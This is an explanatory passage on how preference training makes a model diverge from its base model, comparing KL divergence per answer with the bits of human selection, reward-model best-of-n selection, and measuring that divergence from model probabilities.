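A model that reproduces consistent picks among four diverges from its base model by up to 0.64 nats, or 0.92 bits, on every answer. At that maximum, the total divergence exceeds the 20,000 bits of human selection used to train it after about 22,000 answers. This is possible because the model applies the same preferences each time. In the simplest case, customers want formal letters and the base model writes half its letters formally. The developer needs one bit to learn which style they want, and a model that always follows it diverges by one bit on every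 letter.

The limit on information and the ceiling on divergence can also change separately. If the company collects a million picks instead of 10,000, the limit on information rises a hundredfold, while the ceiling on divergence stays at 0.64 nats. The extra picks help the model select for the right things without making the selection stronger. The company can also train a reward model on the original 10,000 picks and use it to choose among 1,000 drafts, which allows up to 5.91 nats per answer without any more human picks.

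Quality doesn't rise as fast as divergence, because stronger selection adds no information to the reward model. Under Aouad and colleagues' limit, 10,000 pairwise comparisons can't raise the true reward by more than a divergence of 9.9 nats would allow, even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If only one in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, the figure is 5.3 nats. A developer can train the generator to a higher divergence, but that doesn't raise the limit on the gain.

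Someone with access to both models' probabilities can measure the selection per answer fairly directly. The KL divergence is the average evidence one answer gives about which of the two models wrote it. At 0.64 nats per answer, it takes about seven answers on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the trained model. More answers make the estimate of the divergence more precise, but they can't show whether the preference behind it came from 10,000 customers or from one engineer who wrote a rule.
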